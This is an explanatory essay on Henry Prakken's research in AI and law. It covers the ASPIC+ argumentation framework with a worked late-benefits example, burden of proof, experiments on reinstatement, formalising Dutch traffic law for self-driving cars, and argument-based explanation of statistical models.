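# Henry Prakken on making AI systems argue, explain and obey the law

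## Henry Prakken and the logic of legal argument

Henry Prakken is a Dutch scholar of law and artificial intelligence. He studies how a computer can reason with legal rules, which have exceptions, contradict one another and contain terms that need interpreting. Prakken's *Curriculum Vitae* lists master's degrees in law (1985) and philosophy (1988) from Groningen and a doctorate from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam in January 1993, for a thesis that became the book *Logical Tools for Modelling Legal Argument* (1997). He held a chair in legal informatics and legal argumentation at Groningen from 2004 to 2023. Since September 2023 he has been professor of AI and law at Utrecht, where he had taught since 1998. He did much of his work on conflicting rules with the Italian legal theorist Giovanni Sartor, in a collaboration of some thirty years. In 2023 Prakken, Sartor and the computer scientist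 Trevor Bench-Capon shared the CodeX Prize of Stanford's centre for legal informatics.

The field of AI and law dates from the early 1980s and has two competing approaches. In knowledge-based AI, people write down the knowledge (the rules of a benefits statute, say) and program an explicit method of reasoning with it. In data-driven AI, which includes today's large language models, the computer learns statistical patterns from examples. Prakken (2024) describes the trade-off in his inaugural lecture at Utrecht, *Can Computers Argue Like a Lawyer?* Anyone can inspect what a knowledge-based system contains and how it reached a result, but people have to write down everything it knows, and common sense and expert judgment have proved very hard to record in bulk. Data-driven systems avoid this problem but are opaque, often even to specialists. Prakken has always worked on the knowledge-based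 side, using logic.

### Why applying the rules is not enough

The simplest legal program stores a statute as if-then rules and applies them to the facts. Such programs are useful for mass administration. Prakken cites Dutch research from the 1980s and 1990s that found at least one legal defect in more than half of the decisions on social assistance applications. Officials made mistakes with nested conditions and with calculations of amounts and terms, which computers handle correctly.

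Words like "reasonable" are hard to build into a rule-based system because they have what lawyers call open texture, meaning that nothing settles their application to new cases in advance. One statute made a late application for benefits inadmissible unless the applicant had a reasonable excuse for the delay. The designers of a real system, which Prakken takes from Marlies van Eck's 2018 doctoral thesis, had to define that phrase before the first case came in. They decided that an applicant had a reasonable excuse if the application was up to seven days late, and otherwise did not. A computer can apply that rule perfectly, but it will excuse someone who simply forgot for six days and turn away someone who spent eight days in intensive care. Prakken objects partly because the meaning of "reasonable excuse" is ultimately for the judge to decide, and judges tend to look at the circumstances.

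Such a program also cannot give reasons for departing from a rule when a case is unusual. The official can ignore its advice, but will have to find the arguments for doing so without the program's help.

In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more. This isn't true of legal conclusions, since "late, therefore inadmissible" is good reasoning until someone mentions the hospital. Such a rule is *defeasible*, meaning that its conclusion holds unless an exception or a stronger counterargument applies. By his own summary in *Abstracts*, Prakken argued in the 1997 book that legal reasoning can be analysed logically, though people have often concluded otherwise. He said newer logics from AI research can handle exceptions and contradictory sources, as long as logic is treated as a tool used within legal argument and not as a model of the whole of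 it.

In the system he published with Sartor in 1996, every argument still comes from applying rules. But one argument can attack another by applying an incompatible rule, such as an exception or a rival interpretation. Further arguments can then address which is stronger, on legal, ethical or social grounds.

### ASPIC+ step by step

ASPIC+ is the general version of this idea and is named after a European research project of 2004–2007. Prakken published the first full version in 2010 and developed it further with Sanjay Modgil of King's College London. The Dutch police use a program built on it to sort complaints about online fraud. The definitions below follow *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2018).

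Arguments are built from premises and rules. Some premises are axioms, which nobody may attack, and the others are "ordinary" and open to challenge. Rules are strict or defeasible. If you accept the conditions of a strict rule, you must accept its conclusion, whereas a defeasible rule commits you only if there is no good reason against it. An argument is a tree with premises at the leaves and the conclusion at the root, connected by applications of rules. Any part of the tree that leads to an intermediate conclusion is also an argument, called a subargument.

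One argument can attack another in three ways. It can *undermine* the other by contradicting an ordinary premise, *rebut* it by contradicting the conclusion of a defeasible step, or *undercut* it by denying that a defeasible rule applies in the case at hand. The philosopher John Pollock's standard example of undercutting is an object that looks red under a red lamp. The lamp removes the reason for thinking the object is red, without giving a reason to think it is some other colour.

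Whether an attack succeeds usually depends on preferences. A rebuttal *defeats* its target unless the target is strictly stronger. An undercut succeeds whatever the ranking, because someone who undercuts an inference has already stated a preference for not drawing it, and a ranking that reversed this preference would contradict the attack.

This leaves a graph of arguments and defeats. ASPIC+ determines which arguments to accept using a test that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. An argument is *in* if all its defeaters are *out*, and *out* if at least one of its defeaters is *in*. Where these conditions allow more than one answer, the cautious grounded semantics accepts as few arguments as possible, while the bolder preferred semantics considers each maximal set of arguments that can be accepted together.

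Back to the late application. The formalisation here is an illustration, not one that Prakken published. The application was late, the applicant's child was ill, and the applicant was not; treat these facts as axioms. There are four defeasible rules:

- r1: if the application is late, it is inadmissible.
- r2: if the applicant's child was ill, there was a reasonable excuse.
- r3: if there was a reasonable excuse, the application is admissible.
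- r4: if the applicant was not personally ill, there was no reasonable excuse.

Argument A applies r1 to conclude that the application is inadmissible. Argument B applies r2 to conclude that there was an excuse, and then r3 to conclude that the application is admissible. Argument C applies r4, on the view that only the applicant's own illness counts, to conclude that there was no excuse. A and B rebut each other. C and the first step of B also rebut each other, and because the rest of B depends on that step, C attacks the whole of B.

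If r3, the exception, outranks r1, the main rule, and we compare two arguments by the last rule each has applied, then B defeats A but A does not defeat B. The outcome now depends on r2 and r4.

If r2 ranks higher, perhaps because a court has already accepted illness in the family as an excuse, C's attack fails and the first half of B defeats C. Nothing then defeats B, so B is in, A is out, and the agency has to consider the application.

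If r4 ranks higher, C defeats the first half of B and therefore B as a whole. Nothing defeats C, so C is in and B is out. B was A's only defeater, so A is in again. C has *reinstated* A, and the application fails.

If neither rule outranks the other, C and the first half of B defeat each other. The grounded semantics accepts none of the arguments. The preferred semantics allows two sets of arguments, one with B and its excuse, the other with C and A. A is therefore undecided, and Prakken's *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning* (2002) calls such an argument "defensible". This seems to me the right output for a legal assistant, since the rules as ranked do not settle the matter and somebody has to argue about the ranking. In the lecture, Prakken suggests they might weigh the applicant's health or family life against the agency's interest in processing applications efficiently.

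The choice of comparison can change the outcome. ASPIC+ also permits a "weakest link" comparison, which looks at all the defeasible rules in an argument. Under that comparison, if r2 ranked below r1, B would be weaker than A, and the application would fail even though there was a reasonable excuse. This contradicts how people read an "unless" clause.

Where the comparison takes place matters just as much. Suppose r3 also outranks r4, and r4 outranks r2. Someone who compared C with B as a whole would find B stronger, because of its last rule, and would keep B while rejecting the excuse it rests on. ASPIC+ avoids this by comparing arguments at the point where they conflict. In *Some reflections on two current trends in formal argumentation*, Prakken makes this a general criticism of models that rank arguments regardless of their internal structure.

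### Who must prove what, and when

The calculation so far sorts a complete set of arguments, but a hearing doesn't start with one. Someone has to bring up the child's illness, someone has to prove it, and at some point it is too late to do either. For this reason, Prakken and Sartor distinguished three kinds of defeasibility in a 2004 article: that of inferences, that of the legal process, where the outcome depends on what the parties have put forward and proved, and that of the theories of the law that people build to explain their sources.

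Carneades, a model that Prakken published in 2007 with Tom Gordon and the philosopher Douglas Walton, assigns the burden of proof separately for each premise. In the benefits case, lateness would be an ordinary premise, so the agency has to show it, with a postmark for instance. The excuse would be an exception, so the applicant has to raise and support it, and the agency need not prove that there was none. The model also has assumptions, which are accepted until someone questions them, and it distinguishes the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the decision-maker. If the applicant offers only her own word that the child had a fever, that may be enough to make the excuse an issue but not enough to meet the standard of proof for accepting it. A then prevails, even though nobody has shown that the child was well.

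Dialogue games add rules about who may speak and how. In the framework Prakken published in 2005, each move replies to an earlier move by the other side, either attacking it or surrendering to it. The applicant can respond to A by demanding grounds, putting forward B or conceding. If she puts forward B, the agency can answer with C. A 2008 model adds a judge. While the parties plead, the judge mostly mediates, but may rule on whether evidence is admissible and who bears the burden of proof. In the decision phase, the judge also adds arguments, including arguments about priority. If the parties have not ranked r2 and r4, the judge's argument about their priority decides the case.

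Prakken has also tried ASPIC+ on a real judgment, *Popov v. Hayashi*, a Californian dispute over a valuable home-run baseball. One man had almost caught the ball before a crowd knocked him down, and another picked it up. Prakken rebuilt the court's reasoning mainly from rules with exceptions and arguments about whether a rule is valid. He reduced appeals to precedent and social values to arguments about validity. The exercise is good evidence that the framework can express a difficult decision, but not that a computer could have found the arguments, because a human expert supplied them, working from the judgment.

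### Objections to ASPIC+

Logicians have mostly worried about consistency. In 2007 Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud proposed conditions that any system of this kind should meet. For example, accepted conclusions and anything that strictly follows from them should not contradict each other. Amgoud later claimed that ASPIC+ could violate these conditions. One of her examples has three premises, *x*, "*x* implies *y*" and "not *y*", and no inference rules. ASPIC+ accepts all three, although they are inconsistent in classical logic.

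In *Clarifying some misconceptions on the ASPIC+ framework*, Prakken and Modgil replied that without strict rules nothing follows from these premises, so "implies" does not yet have its classical meaning. If one adds all classically valid inferences as strict rules, the framework's notion of consistency coincides with the classical one. They stressed that ASPIC+ is a framework for specifying systems, not itself a system. The reply works against the example, but it also shows how much depends on the user, since the consistency proofs hold only if the strict rules, the axioms and the ranking of arguments meet certain conditions.

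A later counterexample did expose a flaw. Sjur Dyrkolbotn pointed it out privately, and Dung published a variant. It has four ordinary premises, *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, and strict rules by which any three of them imply that the fourth is false. *p* and *q* rank equally, as do *r* and *s*, but there is no ranking across the pairs. Under the 2013 definitions, the argument from *p*, *q* and *r* against *s* counted as strictly weaker than *s*. The argument was at least as weak as *s* because *r* and *s* rank equally, but *s* was not at least as weak as the argument because it is not ranked against *p* or *q*. The same held for the other three arguments, so every attack failed and the framework accepted all four premises together with their negations. Modgil and Prakken's *Corrigendum* of 2018 fixes this by defining "strictly weaker" directly, so that on the comparison at issue a set is weaker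 only if one of its members ranks strictly below every member of the other. The attacks then succeed. They report that the 2013 paper's other results stand.

Another objection is that ASPIC+ does not let anyone rebut the conclusion of a strict step. In *Preferences and Unrestricted Rebut*, Caminada, Modgil and Oren find this unnatural in conversation, although Modgil is also Prakken's co-author on ASPIC+. In their example, John says that Bob will attend two conferences because both have accepted his papers. Mary answers that Bob's budget covers only one trip. John's conclusion that Bob will attend both follows strictly from the claims that he will attend each one, so ASPIC+ does not let Mary attack it. She has to claim that Bob will skip a particular conference, even though she doesn't know which one he will skip.

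Modgil and Prakken defend the restriction on attacks by arguing that a deductive step guarantees its conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject something fallible earlier in the argument. They also point to results showing that freer attacks can violate the consistency conditions. Caminada and colleagues achieve consistency with freer attacks, but only for the grounded semantics and only if every two defeasible rules are comparable, at least as equals, which is a demanding requirement for a body of law. Caminada and colleagues accept the restriction on attacks where a program merely computes what follows from given information, so their objection still applies to the dialogues of the previous section.

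Another reason to limit attacks is to keep computation manageable. Modgil and Prakken let an argument attack only through its final conclusion. Otherwise every extension of an attacking argument would attack too, and with full classical logic a single argument would have infinitely many attackers. Once the graph exists, the cautious reading can be computed in polynomial time, as Cerutti, Thimm and Vallati (2020) note in *An experimental analysis on the similarity of argumentation semantics*. The size of the graph can be the harder problem.

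The repairs have continued. In a September 2025 workshop paper, *On Polymorphic Attacks in the ASPIC+ and ASPICR Formalisms*, Baroni, Cerutti and Giacomin list remaining problems with statements that have several contradictories and with spurious preferences. Their revised version lets sets of arguments attack jointly.

### Do people reason this way?

In Dung's theory, if argument B attacks A and C defeats B, A is reinstated and is as acceptable as if B had never come up. Rahwan and colleagues (2010) tested this on people and found that A regained only part of its acceptability. Some researchers took the result as support for theories in which every attacker weakens an argument, even if another argument has defeated that attacker.

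In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the study with three experiments of 130 people each, compared with 20 people in the original. A typical item began with the argument that the power is out, so Claire cannot charge her phone. The attacking argument was that the TV is playing, so the power is not out. The defending argument was that the TV is broken, so it is not playing. Participants rated the first argument's conclusion on a seven-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true".

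The 103 people who completed the survey saw the arguments one at a time. Their average rating of the first argument was 5.61 when it appeared alone and 5.21 after the attack and defence, a statistically significant drop. The researchers suspected that the surprise of meeting an objection caused the drop, so in the second experiment they showed all three arguments at once. The average was 5.12, not significantly different from 5.21. In the third experiment, participants first read general statements of the possible considerations, for example that a car will halt if its battery is not working. Ratings rose at both stages, but the drop remained.

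The effect is real, but the explanation Prakken had helped propose did not hold up. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues still decline to read the effect as support for "fewer attackers is better". Participants may have seen a different structure from the one the experimenters intended. If "the power is out" and "the power is not out" simply contradict each other, each attacks the other, and the first argument is undecided, as A was when r2 and r4 had no ranking. A lower rating would then be correct under Dung's theory. The first argument also always came first, so the order may have affected the ratings.

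A more basic objection to revising the logic on such evidence is that people are notoriously bad at reasoning with probabilities, yet few think this refutes probability theory. Prakken does think that a theory of good reasoning should use terms that come naturally to people, since otherwise they cannot follow it. Even this requirement is hard for reinstatement to meet. *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2025), a later study, found signs that participants' idea of what it means to defend an argument differs significantly from the researchers', and that instructions and diagrams affect how well people apply the principles.

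## Making self-driving cars obey traffic law

In the benefits case, people supply the facts, argue about the ranking of the rules and can overrule the program. A self-driving car has to work out for itself whether its next move is lawful, usually with no time for anyone to check. In *On how AI & law can help autonomous systems obey the law* (2016), Prakken asked what his field could contribute to this problem. His longer 2017 article uses Dutch traffic law as a case study. He knew of no earlier systematic study of how to design cars that comply with traffic law. Most researchers had written about liability, privacy and the regulation of manufacturers.

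### How the car's task differs from a lawyer's

Most legal software helps people classify past events, whereas a self-driving car must classify each of its own future acts while driving. The car has to see that a light is red, but nobody has to prove it, so there is no problem of evidence in the legal sense. There is also less need for argument and counterargument because the car has no opposing party. Most of its cases are mundane, since it only has to reach its destination within the rules, not decide who is to blame for a collision.

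Prakken also thinks there is less need for a car's behaviour to be explained than for a judge's or an official's. In the position paper Prakken went further and saw "no need" for explanation as long as the car behaved lawfully. If something went wrong and the case came to court, a log file of the system's internal actions might be enough. This premise matters because it removes the usual objection to machine learning in law, which is its opacity.

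The last difference is that people build cars to get somewhere, not to obey the law. Human drivers sometimes break rules in ways that others accept, such as driving a few miles per hour over the limit in a queue of cars doing the same, or changing lanes where this is forbidden to pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming. Prakken concludes that we should see the car's behaviour as "rule-guided", not "rule-governed". The law influences it alongside social conventions, people's goals and common sense, which sometimes override the law. But even a rule-guided car needs information about what the law requires.

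### What Dutch traffic law requires

The two main sources are the Road Traffic Act of 1994 and the lower-ranking Traffic Rules and Signs Regulations of 1990. Most of the concrete rules are in the regulations. These rules are fairly precise because road users have to coordinate quickly, and there are fewer of them than in social security or tax law.

The traffic rules also include priorities for resolving conflicts between them. Traffic lights override signs about giving way, signs override general rules, temporary signs override permanent ones, and the instructions of an authorised official override both signs and rules. If speed limits conflict, the lowest applies. The drafters deliberately separated general rules from exceptions, so the principle that a specific rule beats a general one settles most other conflicts. The Supreme Court closed one remaining gap in 2002, when it ruled that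 a driver carrying out a special manoeuvre, such as pulling out or reversing, must give way to everyone.

Article 5 of the Act is much vaguer. It forbids anyone to cause, or risk causing, danger on the road or obstruction of traffic. It covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule mentions. Because the Act outranks the regulations, Article 5 also creates an exception to any specific rule when following that rule would be dangerous or obstruct traffic.

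Prakken illustrates obstruction with a self-driving Google car that Californian police stopped for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, with a long queue behind it. Google had capped its cars at 25 mph on such roads for safety. Californian law forbids driving so slowly that you impede normal traffic, unless safety, a gradient or the law requires it. In the Netherlands, Prakken says, the car would have violated Article 5. The speed limit would be no defence, because it forbids driving faster but does not permit every lower speed.

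Liability rules determine who pays after an accident, but Prakken also reads them as guidance on how to drive, since a rational driver wants to avoid paying. Article 185 makes the owner of a motor vehicle liable for harm to pedestrians and cyclists unless the accident was due to *force majeure*, meaning circumstances for which the driver bears no blame. Dutch courts seldom accept this defence. A technical defect does not count, and drivers have to expect cyclists without lights and people who suddenly cross the road. If the victim is under 14, the defence succeeds only if the child was reckless to a degree bordering on intent. In accidents between two motor vehicles, only a perfect driver fully escapes liability. A car therefore has to slow down near a bus stop or a blocked view, even if nobody has made a mistake yet.

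### Regimentation, reasoning and training

Prakken compares three ways of getting a car to comply with traffic law. In *regimentation*, designers rule out unlawful behaviour in advance, for instance by checking a model of the system against a model of the law before the car goes on the road. This gives the strongest guarantee, but only if the designers can foresee every situation the car will meet, which they cannot do in open traffic. In the *reasoning* approach, the car contains the rules and works out what they require as it drives. In the *training* approach, the car learns to drive lawfully from many examples, and engineers can test the results but cannot prove them correct. Prakken saw Google's approach as largely based on training.

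Prakken argues that all three need a formal statement of the law. The need is obvious for a car that reasons, and he argues that the other two need one for checking and maintenance. Engineers tested their cars on "play books" of scenarios. Ronald Leenes and Federica Lucivero had warned in 2014 that the version of the law implicit in such scenarios could be incomplete or too simple, and that this would be hard to detect.

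Whether a behaviour is lawful depends on which other rules apply and which of them has priority, so writing a rule number next to each behaviour doesn't help. Someone has to reason through the rules at the design stage, and Prakken thinks doing this reliably takes a formal version of them. That version could also help find unresolved conflicts in the regulations themselves. A year earlier Prakken had asked only for something "semi-formal". He makes the stronger claim because of the hierarchy in Dutch traffic law.

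### Keeping right, with exceptions

His worked example uses three rules, slightly simplified:

- Article 3(1): a driver on a public road is obliged to keep to the rightmost lane.
- Article 13: a driver in a traffic jam on a motorway is not obliged to keep to the rightmost lane.
- Article 82(1): if an authorised official tells a driver to do X, the driver is obliged to do X.

Article 13 outranks Article 3 because it is more specific, so the car may leave the right lane in a traffic jam. Article 82 outranks both because Article 84 gives officials' instructions priority, so the car must still move into the right lane if a police officer orders everyone there. ASPIC+ and similar systems can represent these priorities directly.

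Now suppose an engineer wants the car to choose the fastest lane in a jam. Article 13 alone doesn't justify this policy, since the engineer also has to know what outranks Article 13. Prakken therefore proposes two stages. People first write the law down with its priorities, staying close to the text. Software then compiles this into rules with explicit exceptions:

- Article 3(1): a driver on a public road is obliged to keep right, unless there is an exception to Article 3(1).
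- There is an exception to Article 3(1) if the driver is in a motorway jam, or if an official orders drivers out of the right lane.
- Article 13: a driver in a motorway jam is not obliged to keep right, unless there is an exception to Article 13.

A further step, predicate completion, makes each list exhaustive, so that an exception exists if *and only if* one of the listed conditions holds. The engineer can then link the fastest-lane policy to Article 13 and all its exceptions.

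The published list for Article 13 seems to contain an error. It makes an exception when an official orders drivers *out of* the right lane, but that order is compatible with Article 13. The conflict arises when the official orders them *into* it. Under the printed exception, a driver in a jam who is ordered into the right lane must keep right under Article 82 but is not obliged to under Article 13, although the priorities had already settled the matter. The error is easy to correct, but it is a good reason to leave this step to software.

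Completing the lists of exceptions is a harder problem. Prakken leaves room at the end for "other exceptions", and according to him Article 5 is one of them. A complete list for Article 3(1) would have to include something like "keeping right would cause danger or obstruct traffic", and the formal rules don't determine when that is true.

### What the rules cannot settle

Prakken accepts that a logic with exceptions cannot detect when a new exception is needed or determine whether a manoeuvre is dangerous. It can only apply exceptions that someone has programmed in specific terms.

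Lawyers would turn to precedent here, and researchers in AI and law have models that compare cases by the factors favouring each side. Prakken doubts that these models would help. Their designers mostly had opposing advocates in mind, while a car needs one reliable answer. The Dutch decisions on *force majeure* are also too varied and depend too much on the details of each case. Statistical learning from the case law fails for similar reasons, since it requires a known, stable set of factors and many reasonably consistent decisions. Designers of self-driving cars could still turn court cases into test scenarios.

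Prakken's alternative is to give the car a policy that keeps it within the law, such as a minimum following distance, without defining the full legal meaning of open terms like "danger". Government and industry could agree on such standards, perhaps drawing on the guidelines insurers use to settle liability among themselves. Someone would still have to link each standard to the formal version of the law.

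This looks a lot like the seven-day definition of "reasonable excuse" that Prakken objects to. One difference is that the benefits agency used its definition to turn people away, whereas a car that leaves more room than the law requires usually harms nobody. But caution can cause problems on the road too. Google's 25 mph cap was a policy of this kind, and it caused the queue. A good standard has to satisfy both halves of Article 5.

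One candidate from industry is Intel's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving norms meant to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. Article 185, however, requires drivers to allow for people who don't comply. Intel stated the norms in equations, and *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) translates some of them into a logic of obligation, because nobody could reason about the rules themselves without a logical form. Prakken said this work would remain to be done.

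### Careful driving before moral dilemmas

In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues asked people what a car should do if it must either kill a pedestrian or drive into a wall and kill its passenger. They concluded that it was important to study which "moral algorithms" to program into cars. Prakken thinks "legal algorithms" for careful driving should come first. Such dilemmas hardly ever occur in Dutch case law. The closest case he found involved a driver who swerved at night to avoid a roe deer and crashed into another car. The Supreme Court held that nobody could expect the driver to choose a real risk of serious injury to himself. Dutch courts mostly look at how much care the driver took to avoid such situations.

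He adds that law and ethics almost completely coincide on the road, since both serve safe and efficient traffic. The law also has general exceptions for many cases where ethics seems to require breaking a rule. For example, Dutch law allows a driver to go through a red light when this is safe and is necessary to get a wounded person to hospital quickly.

The evidence from case law is weaker than it looks, because human drivers rarely have time to choose between victims, while a manufacturer can choose years ahead. Prakken's order of priorities still seems right, because anticipation matters on every trip and makes dilemmas over victims rarer.

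### Later attempts to formalise the rules of the road

Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, took up Prakken's call for formal rules. They analysed all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand and wrote the ones relevant to self-driving cars in the logic programming language Prolog. The car sends the program its beliefs about the road, its intentions, and whether the situation is standard or an emergency. The program returns a list of actions, labelled "must" for legal duties and "should" for advice. For example, if visibility is seriously reduced, the car must turn on its headlights and should turn on its fog lights. A regulator could use the program as a virtual driving test without seeing the manufacturer's code.

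The car's perception software still has to interpret the open term "seriously reduced" visibility. Collenette and colleagues also noticed that the Highway Code has an implicit hierarchy, with police officers at the top and everyday rules at the bottom, but they did not model it, although for Prakken this hierarchy was the main reason to formalise the law. Their program also does not check whether its recommendations conflict. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) comes closer to Prakken's first stage. It divides British and American road rules into four priority levels and maps the conflicts between arguments based on them.

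In *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021) object to putting legal reasoning inside the car, and cite Prakken's article as an example of the idea. They say that the computation would take too much power for split-second decisions, and that laws written for human drivers are often vague or irrelevant to a machine. They would give the formal rules to the engineers instead. This is a good objection to the reasoning approach, but Prakken's compiled rules are already a tool for designers, so the two positions are closer than they seem. McLachlan and colleagues also show that formalising the law can expose gaps in it. For example, a driver must make sure that children wear seat belts, but it's unclear who has this duty when there is no driver.

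More recent projects use language models to do the translating. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) covers TR2MTL, which turns German and international traffic rules into formulas of temporal logic, and language models that check the legality of an action while the car is driving. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) describes a translation from natural language into Prolog. This saves labour, but Prakken never thought labour was the main obstacle in traffic law. Language models still easily hallucinate when they have to retrieve the applicable provisions for many different scenarios, according to *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026). Even a left turn can depend on signals, road markings and right-of-way rules together.

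### Waymo on the freeway

On 5 November 2026 three driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that another tried the next day to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesman as saying that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions.

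Neither incident would raise a hard question of priority under Dutch law, where temporary signs override permanent ones and an officer's instruction overrides both. The difficulty seems to be recognising the situation and responding to it. Prakken had pointed to this problem in 2017, citing a report that Google's car detected pedestrians as moving columns of pixels and so could not recognise an officer waving at traffic to stop. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the DMV's conditions for lifting the ban include evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

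Waymo nevertheless claims that its cars are much safer than human drivers, with 82% fewer injury crashes over the miles they have driven without a human driver, as Potter reports. Waymo also pointed out that nobody was hurt in the November incidents. Under a norm like Article 5 this is not a full defence, because behaviour that *may* cause danger is already unlawful. Crash statistics also don't measure obstruction. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's fleet stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

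A car that has entered a closed work zone also needs rules for what to do next. In the 1990s, Prakken and the computer scientist Marek Sergot studied such "contrary-to-duty" obligations, which say what one ought to do after breaking a duty. They distinguished these obligations from exceptions because the original duty still holds. Prakken does not apply this work in the 2017 article.

### Log files and permission to break the rules

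Relying on a log file can go wrong when the company controls what the regulator sees of it, as the Cruise case shows. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked the company's permit after claims that Cruise had shown it a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging.

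The DMV may now request video from a traffic stop, along with data on speed, braking and steering. These data can show what a car did on one occasion, which may be all a court needs. A regulator deciding whether a repair will prevent the next incursion also needs to know why the car drove in. It is therefore defensible to say there is "less need" for explanation for a single trip, but some need remains when a company runs thousands of cars.

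Rule-guided behaviour raises the question of who decides when a violation is acceptable. In *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012), Morignot and Nashashibi imagine a car stuck behind a removal truck on a road with a continuous line, and want to let it overtake. Prakken notes that their rules can take the illegality of an action into account but cannot work out that it is illegal. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes how other researchers use "rulebooks" that rank ethical rules above legal ones, but somebody still has to choose the ranking.

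In the position paper, Prakken treats socially acceptable violations and legal exceptions as the same reasoning problem. They may be logically the same, but they differ in who has the authority to decide. A person who speeds in a queue makes one decision and risks a fine, whereas a manufacturer that programs its cars to speed decides for the whole fleet. If enough cars in the queue are the manufacturer's own, they create the convention that is supposed to excuse them.

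California now lets police act against the manufacturer when a driverless car commits a moving violation. Under rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), officers can issue a "notice of AV noncompliance". Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 July 2026, but the California Assembly's paper gives 1 January. According to the Assembly's paper, the notices carry no specified penalty, whereas a human driver pays a fine and can eventually lose their licence. The DMV has a stronger sanction in its new power to limit how many of a company's cars may drive, and where and when.

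## Explaining statistical results with arguments and precedents

Prakken sees less need for explanation in a self-driving car than in a court or a benefits office, where the people affected can object to a decision. It is hard for a defendant to object to a calculated probability of guilt, or for an applicant to object to a score computed from thousands of earlier applications. Prakken and his colleagues therefore restate such results as reasons for and against a conclusion, so that people can challenge a particular reason. They have done this for Bayesian networks, which can model the evidence in a criminal case, and for classifiers, which learn from past decisions to sort new cases into two groups.

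### Stories, arguments and probabilities in criminal cases

Prakken's Utrecht colleague Floris Bex worked with him and others to develop a theory that combines stories with arguments. A story is a series of causally linked events that explains what the police found. Arguments connect those events to the evidence. For example, a witness says the suspect ran from the house, and witnesses usually tell the truth, so the suspect ran from the house. The defence can attack this argument by pointing out that it was dark. One chooses between the two sides' stories by asking how much of the evidence supports or contradicts each, and how plausible each is where evidence is missing.

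A Bayesian network is a graph of variables with probabilities, used to compute how evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis. In 2017 Sjoerd Timmer, Prakken and colleagues published a two-phase method for extracting arguments from such a network. The first phase starts from the hypothesis and traces the chains of variables that could be relevant to it. The second adds the observations, builds arguments along those chains and calculates their strengths from the network.

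These arguments inherit any mistakes in the network. Prakken therefore also considers argumentation useful for debating the expert's report. Critics may ask where a probability came from, whether two pieces of evidence are independent, or whether the expert overlooked a hypothesis. The network cannot represent such objections, but an argument graph can record them and their answers.

In 2020 Prakken analysed the Simonshaven murder case, in which a man stood trial for killing his wife on a walk in the woods and said that a stranger had attacked them. He laid out the inferences from the evidence, and the attacks on them, for comparison with Bayesian and story-based analyses of the same case. He was not trying to show that his approach was better. A Bayesian would object that an argument graph shows where the evidence conflicts but not how much each item counts, and that anyone who ranks the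 arguments is judging probabilities without the rules that keep such judgments coherent. This objection is strong when a case rests on many weak clues. It is weaker when an expert has simply guessed a figure, although a Bayesian can at least try other values and see whether the result changes.

### Factors and the a fortiori constraint

To explain the outputs of classifiers, Prakken drew on the way lawyers argue from precedent. Researchers in AI and law describe a precedent by its *factors*, which are features that favor one side or the other but don't decide the case alone. Suppose a company sues a rival for misusing a trade secret. It counts in the company's favor if the rival bribed an employee, and in the rival's favor if the company had told outsiders the secret.

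In 2011 the philosopher John Horty made this a precise constraint. A new case must go the same way as a precedent if it has every factor that favoured the precedent's winner and no additional factor against that side. The new case is then at least as strong for that side, so the same result follows *a fortiori*, and the precedent *forces* the outcome. If the precedent had factors P for the winner and C against, and the new case has P′ and C′ for and against the same side, the precedent forces the outcome when P ⊆ P′ and C′ ⊆ C.

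The two precedents below and the new case they leave open come from *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (Prakken and Ratsma, 2022). The forced case is an added illustration.

| Case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent 1 | deception, security measures | obtainable elsewhere, told outsiders | plaintiff won |
| Precedent 2 | bribery | obtainable elsewhere, told outsiders | defendant won |
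| New case | deception, bribery, security measures | told outsiders | forced for the plaintiff |
| New case | bribery, security measures | reverse-engineerable, told outsiders | open |

The first new case has both factors that favoured the plaintiff in Precedent 1, plus bribery, and fewer factors favouring the defendant, so Precedent 1 requires a decision for the plaintiff. It does not require one in the second new case, which involves no deception and a product that can be reverse-engineered. Precedent 2 does not require a decision for the defendant in the second case either, because the plaintiff in that case took security measures and the information was not obtainable elsewhere.

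In *A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint*, Prakken (2021) reduced the test for whether a precedent forces the outcome of a new case to a list of relevant differences between the two cases. These are the factors for the precedent's winning side that the new case lacks, and the factors against that side that only the new case has. The precedent forces the outcome exactly when the list is empty.

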